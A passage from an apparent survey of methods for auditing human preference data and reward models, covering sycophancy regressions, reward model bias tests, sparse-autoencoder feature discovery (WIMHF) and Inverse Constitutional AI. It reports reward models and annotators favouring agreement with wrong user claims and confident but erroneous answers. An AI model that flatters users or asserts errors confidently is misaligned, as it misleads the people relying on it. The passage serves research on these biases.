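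The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Individual features changed a response's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points (a coefficient of 0.24). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. Separate questions covered agreement with the user's stated and implied beliefs, but their effects could not be reliably separated, so Sharma and colleagues reported a combined effect.

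This design is weak because it included no question about whether the user was right. When the user is right, agreeing is a good answer. Controlling for truthfulness helps, but the analysis still estimates one average effect of agreement across users who were right and users who were wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then measured the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

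| Claims by users | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that annotators simply like flattery. For Community Alignment, this seems right. The case is less clear for Chatbot Arena, where the largest margin in the table is for invalid moral claims. (The researchers reported any category with more than 100 pairs, so a single cell could be noisy.)

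Whether the preference for agreement counts as "weak" also depends on how one treats ties, which make up 40% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a 59% win rate could raise a behaviour from 20% to about 90% of responses in one round at $\beta=0.1$. These win rates don't control for length or warmth, so agreement may not explain all of the preference.

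Even a preference for agreeing with valid claims could cause problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most users in a dataset are right, a model may learn that agreement is rewarded and also agree with users who are wrong.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Experimenters can create the variation they want to study instead of relying on what is already in the data, as a regression does. Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write either with authority or with caution and uncertainty, then asked crowdworkers to check the answers for errors and look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

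| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The assertive answers had the most errors and the cautious ones the fewest, but the crowdworkers reported the opposite. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, but that doesn't explain why the crowdworkers thought them less accurate.

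The error rates from the researchers' own checks are rough estimates. They divided the 300 answers among five instructions (two others varied the complexity of the language), so each had at most about 60, and the people checking had designed the study. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by small samples.

In a separate analysis, Hosking and colleagues regressed overall quality ratings on ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors had only a small weight. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but the researchers couldn't tell which caused which.

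These findings mean that controlling for crowdworkers' accuracy scores can hide the bias. If assertiveness has already inflated those scores, an auditor who includes them in the regression might wrongly conclude that assertiveness has little effect of its own. The accuracy scores therefore need to come from someone who checked the facts.

### Biases that remain in strong reward models

Reward models are much easier to experiment on than annotators because they can score any text at almost no cost. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of texts that differed in one feature and tested five public reward models on them. Four were recent, including the leader on the RewardBench2 benchmark, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

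The test for length bias used school maths problems, where a correct answer can be padded without becoming wrong. It compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct one (171 words on average) and with a verbose correct one (477 words). The DeBERTa model was biased towards verbose answers, as expected. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

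Accuracy fell for all five, by an average of 22.6%, when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with a hedge, much like Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. The position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions also mattered, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right without help, then added a suggestion from the user. An ideal reward model would always favour agreement with the suggestion when it was right and never when it was wrong.

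| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The AllenAI model has the best score in the second column and nearly the worst in the first, so a test that only included users who were right would not have revealed the problem. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different base models, and their error rates range from 24% to 43%, so preference labels can't fully explain the errors.

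Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend slightly on which language model's writing a response resembles. They measured how predictable each response was to one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. Their proposed correction reduced the biases involving length, hedging and position, but they consider the biases involving agreement and model style unsolved.

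None of this measures annotators directly. A reward model can pick up a bias from its base model, from labels written by other models, or from an attempt to fix something else, as the reversed length bias shows. Most of the tests used questions with a checkable answer, so they give little idea of how large the same biases are in open-ended advice.

### What nobody put on the list

Arena's regression covered length and Markdown in 2024, and later added emojis, sentiment, screen position and shared organisation. Before they were added, any of these four could have biased votes without appearing in the results, or could have inflated the coefficient of a correlated feature already in the regression.

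To estimate how much a missing feature might matter, Sharma and colleagues left out each of their features in turn and refitted the regression. The remaining effects stayed fairly consistent. This suggests that missing a feature similar to those on the list would not distort the other effects much, but it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of features. A high prediction rate doesn't rule out an important missing feature either, because a feature that appears in a small share of pairs can decide most of those pairs and barely change the overall rate.

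None of their 24 questions was about refusing a request, which had the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena. A longer list might have included refusals, but a question about sustainability seems very unlikely, even though responses with that feature often lost in Community Alignment.

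## Finding unlisted biases with sparse autoencoders

To find a bias that nobody suspected, an auditor needs a way to identify how responses differ without relying on anyone's guesses. Movva and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents a dense list of numbers using a few active features from a larger dictionary. Their method, WIMHF (*What's In My Human Feedback?*), learns features from the response pairs, describes each one in words, and estimates how each relates to annotators' choices. It produced the finding about sustainability in Community Alignment.

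This invented record illustrates the steps. A user asks why their houseplant has yellow leaves. Response A is "Ha, what a drama queen! Go easy on the watering can and it'll forgive you." Response B is "This usually means overwatering. Let the top three centimetres of soil dry out before you water again, and check that the pot drains." The annotator chooses B.

### From two responses to a few features

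An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Movva and colleagues use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which gives 1,536 numbers for each response, and subtract response B's list from response A's. Much of what the responses share, such as being about houseplants, cancels out. If the embeddings had only three numbers, (0.52, 0.16, 0.31) for A and (0.30, 0.70, 0.29) for B, the difference $e_\Delta$ would be (0.22, −0.54, 0.02).

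These numbers capture how A differs from B, but none of them means anything on its own. An SAE looks for more meaningful units. Its encoder converts the difference into a list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the difference from them:

$$z = \text{BatchTopK}\big(W_{enc}(e_\Delta - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error $\|\hat{e}_\Delta - e_\Delta\|^2$. The BatchTopK step sets most activations to zero, keeping only the $B \cdot K$ strongest in a batch of $B$ pairs. A pair with many differences can therefore use more than $K$ features, and a simpler pair fewer. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) justify this restriction in *Position* on the grounds that a dataset may contain many concepts, but a single text usually contains only a few. The restriction often produces features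 that each match one concept.

For the houseplant pair, a dictionary might have three features that point along (0.8, −0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The dot products of these directions with the difference give activations of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.02. If the SAE keeps the two strongest, $z$ becomes (0.5, −0.3, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the difference almost exactly, as (0.22, −0.54, 0).

A positive activation means response A has more of the feature, and a negative one means response B does. Most SAEs set negative activations to zero, so a feature that B has more of would look the same as one that neither response has. Movva and colleagues found that such SAEs waste space by learning many features twice, once for each response, so they allowed negative values.

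Movva and colleagues train a separate SAE on each dataset, with 32 features, of which about four are active per pair. The SAEs that researchers use to study the inside of language models may have tens of thousands. Since 32 is also far below 1,536, the features can't capture every difference between two responses. To encourage a mix of broad and narrow features, the training loss also includes the error from rebuilding each difference with only the first eight.

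Larger dictionaries mostly added near-duplicates. Increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 lowered the share that were both distinct and well described from 39.3% to 29.2%, and didn't improve predictions of annotators' choices. The number of distinct features still rose, from 24 to 72 in Community Alignment, so an auditor looking for rare biases might prefer the longer list.

None of this uses the annotators' labels, so a developer can check which preferences a set of responses could measure before paying anyone to compare them. But the SAE tends to learn features that help reconstruct the embeddings, so it may miss a feature that barely affects the embedding but matters a lot to annotators.

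### Naming a feature and testing the name

To describe a feature, GPT-5 reads five response pairs from the top 5% of that feature's activations and writes a short phrase, such as "uses an informal, joking tone". As a simplification, the prompt describes the two responses in a pair as differing along a single axis, though a typical pair has about four active features. Movva and colleagues repeat this with different examples until they have five candidate descriptions.

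Movva and colleagues then test each candidate on 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reads the description and outputs +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. The *fidelity* of a description is the Pearson correlation between these outputs and the activations. On the houseplant pair, the output for the joking tone should be +1, which has the same sign as the activation of 0.5. They keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, but discard the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of features tested.

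This threshold is fairly low. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and a description with that correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation in the activations. The average fidelity was 0.33, or 11% of the variation. A perfect description would score below 1, because answers of +1, −1 or 0 can't reflect how strong an activation is, but it would score about 0.8 if the activations were normally distributed. So a feature that passes is almost certainly related to its description, though the description may leave out most of what activates it.

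The Reddit results show how feature descriptions can mislead. According to the list of features, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises a comment's win rate by 29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10, with both figures controlling for length. The two features presumably respond to different things, but an auditor couldn't tell from the descriptions alone what those things are. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations.

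To see whether the SAE was necessary, they ran the same procedure on two simpler sets of 32 features. One set was the embedding dimensions that varied most, and the other came from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most.

| Source of the 32 features | Mean fidelity | Passed the fidelity test | Passed and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
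| Embedding dimensions | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| PCA | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The SAE's features are clearly easier to describe, at least by this measure. But nearly 13 of 32 raw dimensions also passed (second row), which is further evidence that the test is lenient. The yield of usable features is also uncertain. The ablation gives 18.0 distinct, well-described features per dataset, or 56%, whereas the experiment on dictionary size gives 39.3% for what appears to be the same setting. The published lists contain an average of 22.9 features that passed, not 19.6.

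### From a feature to a win rate

In the last step, Movva and colleagues fit the regression from the previous section separately for each feature, controlling only for the difference in word count. They rescale both variables to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that, in the houseplant dataset, the joking tone has a coefficient of −0.3, length has a coefficient of 0.2, and the constant term is zero. If A is two standard deviations more jokey than B and 0.1 standard deviations shorter, its log-odds of winning are −0.6 − 0.02 = −0.62, or a 35% chance.

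The annotator may have chosen B for a reason other than the joke, since B also had more of the second feature, which might be "gives concrete detail". And because each feature has its own regression, the same effect can be attributed to two features that usually occur together. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowers the win rate by 48 points, and writing prose without an outline or letter template lowers it by 35. These effects surely overlap, so adding them would count part of the same effect twice.

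The reported change in win rate is A's chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B does. Since Movva and colleagues randomly swapped the two responses, these chances should be about equally far from 50%, on opposite sides. A change of −48 points therefore means that a prose answer wins about 26% of the time against an equally long answer with lists, and a change of +10 points means a win rate of 55%.

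### What the validation can and can't prove

Movva and colleagues first tested whether the features predict annotators' choices. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the results with those of a regression on all 1,536 embedding differences and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B.

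| Dataset | SAE features | Full embedding | Reward model | SAE gain as a share of reward model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, the SAE features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing and 84% of the full embedding's. (These are averages of the five datasets' percentages. Dividing the average gains instead gives 65% and 85%.) The Chatbot Arena result is strong, given that only about four features are active per pair. In HH-RLHF, however, the features don't capture most of what the reward model learned about annotators' choices, so an audit that found no problem there would be much less reassuring.

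The regression uses the features' activations, not their descriptions, so it could reach a good AUC even if every description were wrong. The comparison with annotators' written explanations does test the descriptions. As reported earlier, 60.4% of explanations in Community Alignment matched at least one of the four active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features. If matches were independent, a single active feature would match about 21% of the time and an inactive one about 10%.

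However, the judging model was instructed to ignore direction, so an annotator who praised a response for discussing AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI". The result is good evidence that the active features concern subjects that annotators noticed, but not that the method gets the direction of their preferences right. It also covers only one dataset, whose annotators were, unusually, asked for their reasons.

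Movva and colleagues put each dataset's top ten features into one regression, and three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated the 47 that remained significant. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The researchers judged whether the descriptions were clear and worth exploring, not whether they were accurate, and Movva and colleagues call the exercise a basic "sniff test". Nobody rated the weaker features, so the exercise provides little evidence about them.

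A stronger test would be to add or remove one feature in a response, keep everything else the same, and ask people to choose again. Hosking and colleagues did this in a simpler form with assertive and cautious answers. Movva and colleagues didn't do it for any of their features.

The features seem fairly stable. On HH-RLHF, the researchers retrained the SAE with another random seed, then reran the whole method with another embedding model, and matched each original feature to the new one with the most similar description. Most of the matches they give as examples are close, such as two versions of refusing to give harmful advice. But one feature, not giving instructions for "harmful or rude" actions, was matched with answering briefly and without detail, which is very different for a safety audit. The method matches every feature to its nearest neighbour, even when the two aren't similar,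 and the researchers don't say how many matches were good.

The version published at ICLR 2026 adds these robustness tests, the comparison with PCA, the experiment on dictionary size and a discussion of limitations. The main results are the same as in the preprint that Movva and colleagues released in October 2025. The published version removes a small inconsistency between the preprint's text and a caption that gave the match rates as 59.9% and 33.7%. Its wording is also more careful about causation. The feature lists count features that "predict" preference, where the preprint had "affect".

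### What annotators reward in seven datasets

Five of the seven datasets have already been mentioned in this section. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, and the Tulu 3 mixture, which combines preference data from several sources. Movva and colleagues filtered all seven to remove non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers. In total, 160 features passed the fidelity test, and 98 of these predicted annotators' choices.

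| Dataset | Passed | Predictive | Largest increase in win rate (points) | Largest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | Markdown formatting (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Neutral, non-profane tone (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection; engaging with violent or illegal requests (both −14) |
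| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | Long, reflective essay (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal response (−34) |

Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets, so smaller effects reach significance in it. Its high count therefore isn't evidence that its annotators had more preferences. Effect sizes aren't directly comparable across the datasets either. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared only the best and worst of four ranked responses, and for Reddit they kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least twice as many upvotes. Both choices remove close calls and tend to make effects look larger.

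Annotators generally preferred direct, relevant answers, and they preferred structured formatting to paragraphs of prose. Earlier studies had found the same preferences, so it is reassuring that WIMHF recovers them without researchers specifying them in advance. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset.

Because each SAE has its own features, comparing datasets required a common measure. Movva and colleagues picked a set of general features and had GPT-5-mini judge which response showed each one more, in 10,000 random pairs from every dataset. They then estimated the change in win rate as before. Several preferences reversed:

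| Feature | Raises the win rate in | Lowers it in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of substantive advice | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | PRISM, HH-RLHF |
| Critical stance that emphasises harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

In PRISM, informality had the largest effect of any feature in this comparison. Preferences in Reddit and Chatbot Arena tended to be the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment.

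A reversal can come from differences in the prompts and responses rather than in the annotators' tastes. PRISM's annotators were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects like abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to offend. People wrote the Reddit responses, while language models wrote those in PRISM, so the Reddit jokes may also have been funnier. If the same annotator would like the jokes on Reddit and dislike those in PRISM, then the prompts and responses explain the reversal, and neither set of labels is wrong.

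### Mixing datasets with opposite preferences

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train a reward model. If the model can't distinguish the datasets by their prompts, opposite preferences for a feature partly cancel, and each dataset's influence is proportional to the number of its pairs that differ in that feature. Suppose one dataset has 10,000 pairs, 30% of which differ in informality, and the informal response wins 60% of those. Another has 20,000 pairs, only 5% of which differ, and the informal response wins 40% of those. Together, informal responses win 2,200 of 4,000 comparisons, or 55%, even though they lose most of the comparisons in the larger dataset.

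A real reward model does see the prompt, so it may learn that jokes are good in reply to a Reddit post and bad in reply to a question about religion. But when a prompt resembles both kinds of prompt, or neither, the labels don't settle which preference should apply. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences might "wash out" or affect the model in unexpected ways, but they didn't train a model on a mixture to test this.

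Datasets can conflict on safety as well as style. Complying with requests that break content guidelines raises the win rate by 10 points in the Tulu 3 mixture, while fulfilling a harmful request lowers it by 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF. The two descriptions differ slightly and may cover requests of different severity, but a developer planning to combine the datasets would still want to read the relevant response pairs first.

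### Biases that the features can miss

Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of choices in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. None of the 24 features that WIMHF kept for HH-RLHF describes this agreement. The closest is "expresses affirmation/well-wishing", which had no effect on the win rate.

One likely reason is that WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompt. "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic after a false claim and accurate after a true one, but its embedding is the same in both cases. Movva and colleagues left the prompt out because including it hardly improved predictions on average. The average AUC was 0.717 for responses alone, 0.722 with the prompt added, and 0.726 with terms for the interaction between prompt and response. For HH-RLHF, however, the interaction terms raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, so at least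 some of its annotators' preferences depended on how the response related to the prompt.

WIMHF is also poorly suited to detecting factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objective answers partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture which answer is correct. If annotators prefer confident answers that contain more errors, WIMHF might detect the preference for confidence but probably not the errors. Because of these omissions, finding few suspicious features could mean either that the labels are clean or that the features can't express the problem.

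### Do simpler methods work as well?

SAEs have a mixed record outside preference data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a headline made the front page. For each task they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on either a language model's raw internal activations or the SAE features computed from them. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the probe that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the results on test data.

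Adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance when data were plentiful and brought no meaningful gain when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In separate comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on noisy labels and often on shifted test data. SAE probes that gathered features from every token in the text, instead of just the last, beat the ordinary baseline on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baseline in a similar way.

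WIMHF's prediction results fit the same pattern. The full embedding had a higher AUC than the SAE features in all five datasets, as expected, since the features are computed from the embedding and lose some of its information. But WIMHF is meant for discovery rather than prediction. Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results concern acting on known concepts, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, while SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified. Movva is a lead author of both works and so has a stake in the method, but the distinction is sound, because a probe for sustainability would outperform an SAE only after someone had thought to look for sustainability.

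The distinction doesn't fully answer Kantamneni and colleagues' study, because they also tested discovery. One SAE feature that appeared to respond to ungrammatical text led them to sentences labelled as grammatical in CoLA, a well-known dataset. When they checked CoLA labels against a majority vote of three language models, 25% disagreed. Another feature showed that, in a dataset meant to separate human writing from AI writing, the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. But they found that ordinary logistic regression could uncover the same flaws, so these results don't show an advantage for SAEs.

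The equivalent for preference data would be to fit a regression to the full embedding differences and have a language model describe the pairs on which the regression is most confident. Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with PCA, raw dimensions, and a prompting method, but not with this approach. It might well find the preference for lists in Community Alignment. It would be less suited to separating a dozen smaller preferences, since a single classifier gives only one score. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of SAEs and say that their study isn't a wholesale critique.

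Several of Kantamneni and colleagues' other results apply only partly to WIMHF. They used general-purpose SAEs with at least 16,000 features, trained on language model activations, while each WIMHF dictionary has 32 features and comes from the dataset under study. For example, one of their features identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" nearly perfectly (an AUC of 0.99), but did much worse on French translations (0.64). WIMHF avoids this failure as long as an auditor uses the features only on the data that produced them. Wrong descriptions are a more general problem. Another of Kantamneni and colleagues' features could identify places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". WIMHF's fidelity test is designed to catch such mistakes, but a description can pass with only a weak correlation to the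 feature.

The criticism applies most directly once a bias has been discovered. If an auditor already knows that annotators penalize refusals and wants to find every affected record, the task is to detect a known concept, and a probe or a language model that reads each pair may do this better than the SAE feature. Movva and colleagues switched to a language model to compare datasets, but they still used SAE activations to choose which Chatbot Arena labels to change.

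## Inferring features with language models and from reward models

WIMHF finds a feature first and then describes it in words. A language model can work in the opposite order by reading a comparison, proposing a reason for the choice, and checking that reason against other labels. Researchers can also have a model score a fixed list of attributes, or analyze a reward model already trained on the labels.

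### Written principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, infer a short list of written principles from a preference dataset. In constitutional AI, developers write the principles (the "constitution") and a language model uses them to label data. Inverse Constitutional AI, or ICAI, starts from the labels and looks for at most $n$ principles that let a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. It has five steps:

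1. A language model reads two responses and the annotator's choice, then proposes principles that would explain the choice. For the outfit record, it might write "select the response that names specific garments" or "select the response that avoids unrelated environmental advice".
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles by their embeddings.
3. One principle, picked at random, represents each cluster.
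4. For each remaining principle, a language model rereads the pairs and votes for the first response, the second, or "not relevant".
5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, or that are relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top $n$.

A developer can then give the finished list to a language model as instructions for labelling new pairs, or turn it into a rubric for scoring responses.

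Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, which has 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. They also flipped every label, so that the "preferred" response was the one most people had rejected. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels without a constitution, and with 66% on unseen pairs when given a constitution inferred from 65 flipped pairs. The principles therefore contained information about the labels that the model would not have assumed. Without the testing and filtering steps, agreement on flipped data was no better than chance, so a language model's first guesses at the reasons for the labels are of little use on their own.

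### What the principles found

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, selected those that looked like problems, and had GPT-4o-mini test them on about 13,000 pairs. The first number in the table is the percentage of relevant pairs in which the principle matched the annotators' choice. The number in brackets is the percentage of pairs to which the principle was relevant.

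| Principle, in brief: select the response that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is "overly lengthy" | 57.1 (97.1) | 57.7 (96.9) | 52.2 (80.4) |
| is shorter and better structured | 42.9 (95.5) | 42.7 (94.6) | 47.4 (98.6) |
| includes redundant material | 39.7 (12.8) | 35.1 (3.0) | 44.7 (7.3) |
| uses a numbered list | 62.3 (45.5) | 71.6 (17.7) | 73.4 (12.2) |
| takes a firm position without nuance | 57.1 (11.4) | 49.1 (31.2) | 58.6 (10.8) |
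| puts neutrality ahead of information | 40.8 (10.2) | 58.0 (46.2) | 50.0 (2.2) |

The preferences for length and lists match earlier findings, but the wording of the first principle is misleading. It's hard to believe that 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs contain an "overly lengthy" response. GPT-4o-mini probably just picked the longer one, which would explain why the second row is almost a mirror image of the first. Annotators chose against redundant information in all three datasets, so they seem to like longer answers but not padding. The percentages don't control for other features, so some of the preference for lists may be a preference for length.

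Findeis and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the bias towards assertive answers is notably common in political contexts. The principle "lacks neutrality in political matters" matched 49.6% of choices in Chatbot Arena and 38.9% in PRISM. It matched 55.6% in AlpacaEval, but was relevant to only about nine pairs there.

### ICAI against WIMHF

Movva and colleagues compared their method, WIMHF, with ICAI on five datasets. They took the top ten features from each method and counted how many significantly predicted the labels after controlling for length. They did this for each method separately and also with all 20 features in the same regression.

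| Significant features | Arena | Community Alignment | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | Reddit | Total of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIMHF, separate | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 43 |
| ICAI, separate | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 28 |
| WIMHF, joint | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 34 |
| ICAI, joint | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 21 |

WIMHF found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as ICAI in total, though ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF in the joint test. ICAI's top ten principles did not include the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena or the dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment. Its significant principles were broader, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics".

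ICAI's ranking rule helps explain this. Suppose that in 130 of 1,000 pairs, the responses differ in how much they emphasize sustainability, and a principle against that emphasis picks the winner in 67% of those pairs. It gets 87 votes right and 43 wrong, and its score is the difference, 44. A vague principle that is relevant to 900 pairs and right in only 55% of them scores 90, so it ranks higher even though it is much less accurate on the pairs where it applies.

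The comparison also favours WIMHF in some ways. Movva and colleagues selected WIMHF's features by the size of their coefficients after controlling for length, which is close to what the significance test measures. ICAI's ranking ignores length. WIMHF's features also entered the regression as SAE activations, whereas an ICAI principle has to predict the labels through its wording. When Findeis and colleagues examined 400 candidates instead of ten, they did find the preference for numbered lists in Chatbot Arena.

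WIMHF looks like the better choice for a large dataset that may contain narrow, unexpected biases. ICAI is more practical when there are only a few dozen labels. Findeis and colleagues used it to infer principles for two individual Chatbot Arena users from 9 and 12 votes, though this left no votes for testing.

### Fixed lists of attributes

An auditor who already knows which attributes matter does not need to discover them. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model score each response on 13 attributes, including factuality, readability, relevance, bias, repetition and excessive length. They then fitted the same kind of regression that auditors use to measure suspected biases, with one weight for each standardised score, and used the weighted sum as the reward model. With so few weights, the reward model is much less able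 to learn odd patterns from the labels. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data, used one model to select the best of up to 256 responses, and scored the selected responses with the other. The two compositional models' scores stayed much closer to each other than those of two ordinary reward models.

The responses selected by compositional models also seemed better. When a compositional model picked the best of 16 responses to HH-RLHF prompts, Claude 2 preferred its pick to a random one 74% of the time. For an ordinary reward model of the same size, the figure was 59%. On SHP, a dataset of answers from online forums, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error. These are a language model's judgements, so they don't show that people would agree.

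The weights show which attributes predict the labels. Go and colleagues found that the attributes' order of importance was generally the same whether GPT-3.5 or the much smaller Flan-T5 did the scoring, which makes the ranking less likely to be a quirk of one model. But some attributes on the list, like helpfulness, are so close to overall quality that a large weight on them would explain very little. A bias that isn't on the list can also affect the weight of an attribute that is. If annotators like bullet points and the scoring model gives bulleted answers high readability scores, the regression will give readability too much weight.

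*PrefPalette* (2025) uses a list of 19 attributes covering sociolinguistic norms and cultural values. It builds them into the internal representations of a preference model and learns how much each one matters in different social contexts. The paper reports higher accuracy and greater robustness to changes in preferences over time. But the researchers didn't directly check the learned attributes against human annotations, so an attribute with a large weight may not represent what its name suggests.

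Fixed lists work well for comparing datasets because each attribute has the same definition in every dataset. Because the scoring model sees the prompt, fixed lists can also cover agreement with the user, which WIMHF tends to miss.

### The labelling model's own preferences

Both approaches depend on a language model's judgement, and language models don't weigh responses exactly as people do. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) found that models prioritised some factors differently from people, though less so when judging text than when writing it. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applied WIMHF's win-rate measure to language models acting as judges. For responses that fulfilled rather than refused a sensitive request, the change in win rate was about four points lower with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge than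 with people. That is a difference of only about two points in the win rate itself, and the other models were closer to people.

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ratings of code could have much the same overall distribution as experts' ratings, even though the model hadn't learned what drove the experts' decisions in particular cases.

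In ICAI, the model's own preferences can make a constitution look more informative than it is. On the original AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. High agreement with ordinary labels is therefore weak evidence for the principles, because the model might have made the same choices without them. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their experiment with flipped labels is useful because of it.

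A more basic problem is that a language model will produce a reason for almost any choice. It might cite practical details if told that the tuxedo answer won, or concern for cost and the environment if told that the rental answer did. Testing on other pairs removes many invented reasons, but some will pass by chance. If the labels were coin flips and each of 400 principles applied to 100 pairs, about 11 would still match at least 60% of the labels. An auditor can check for this by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure.

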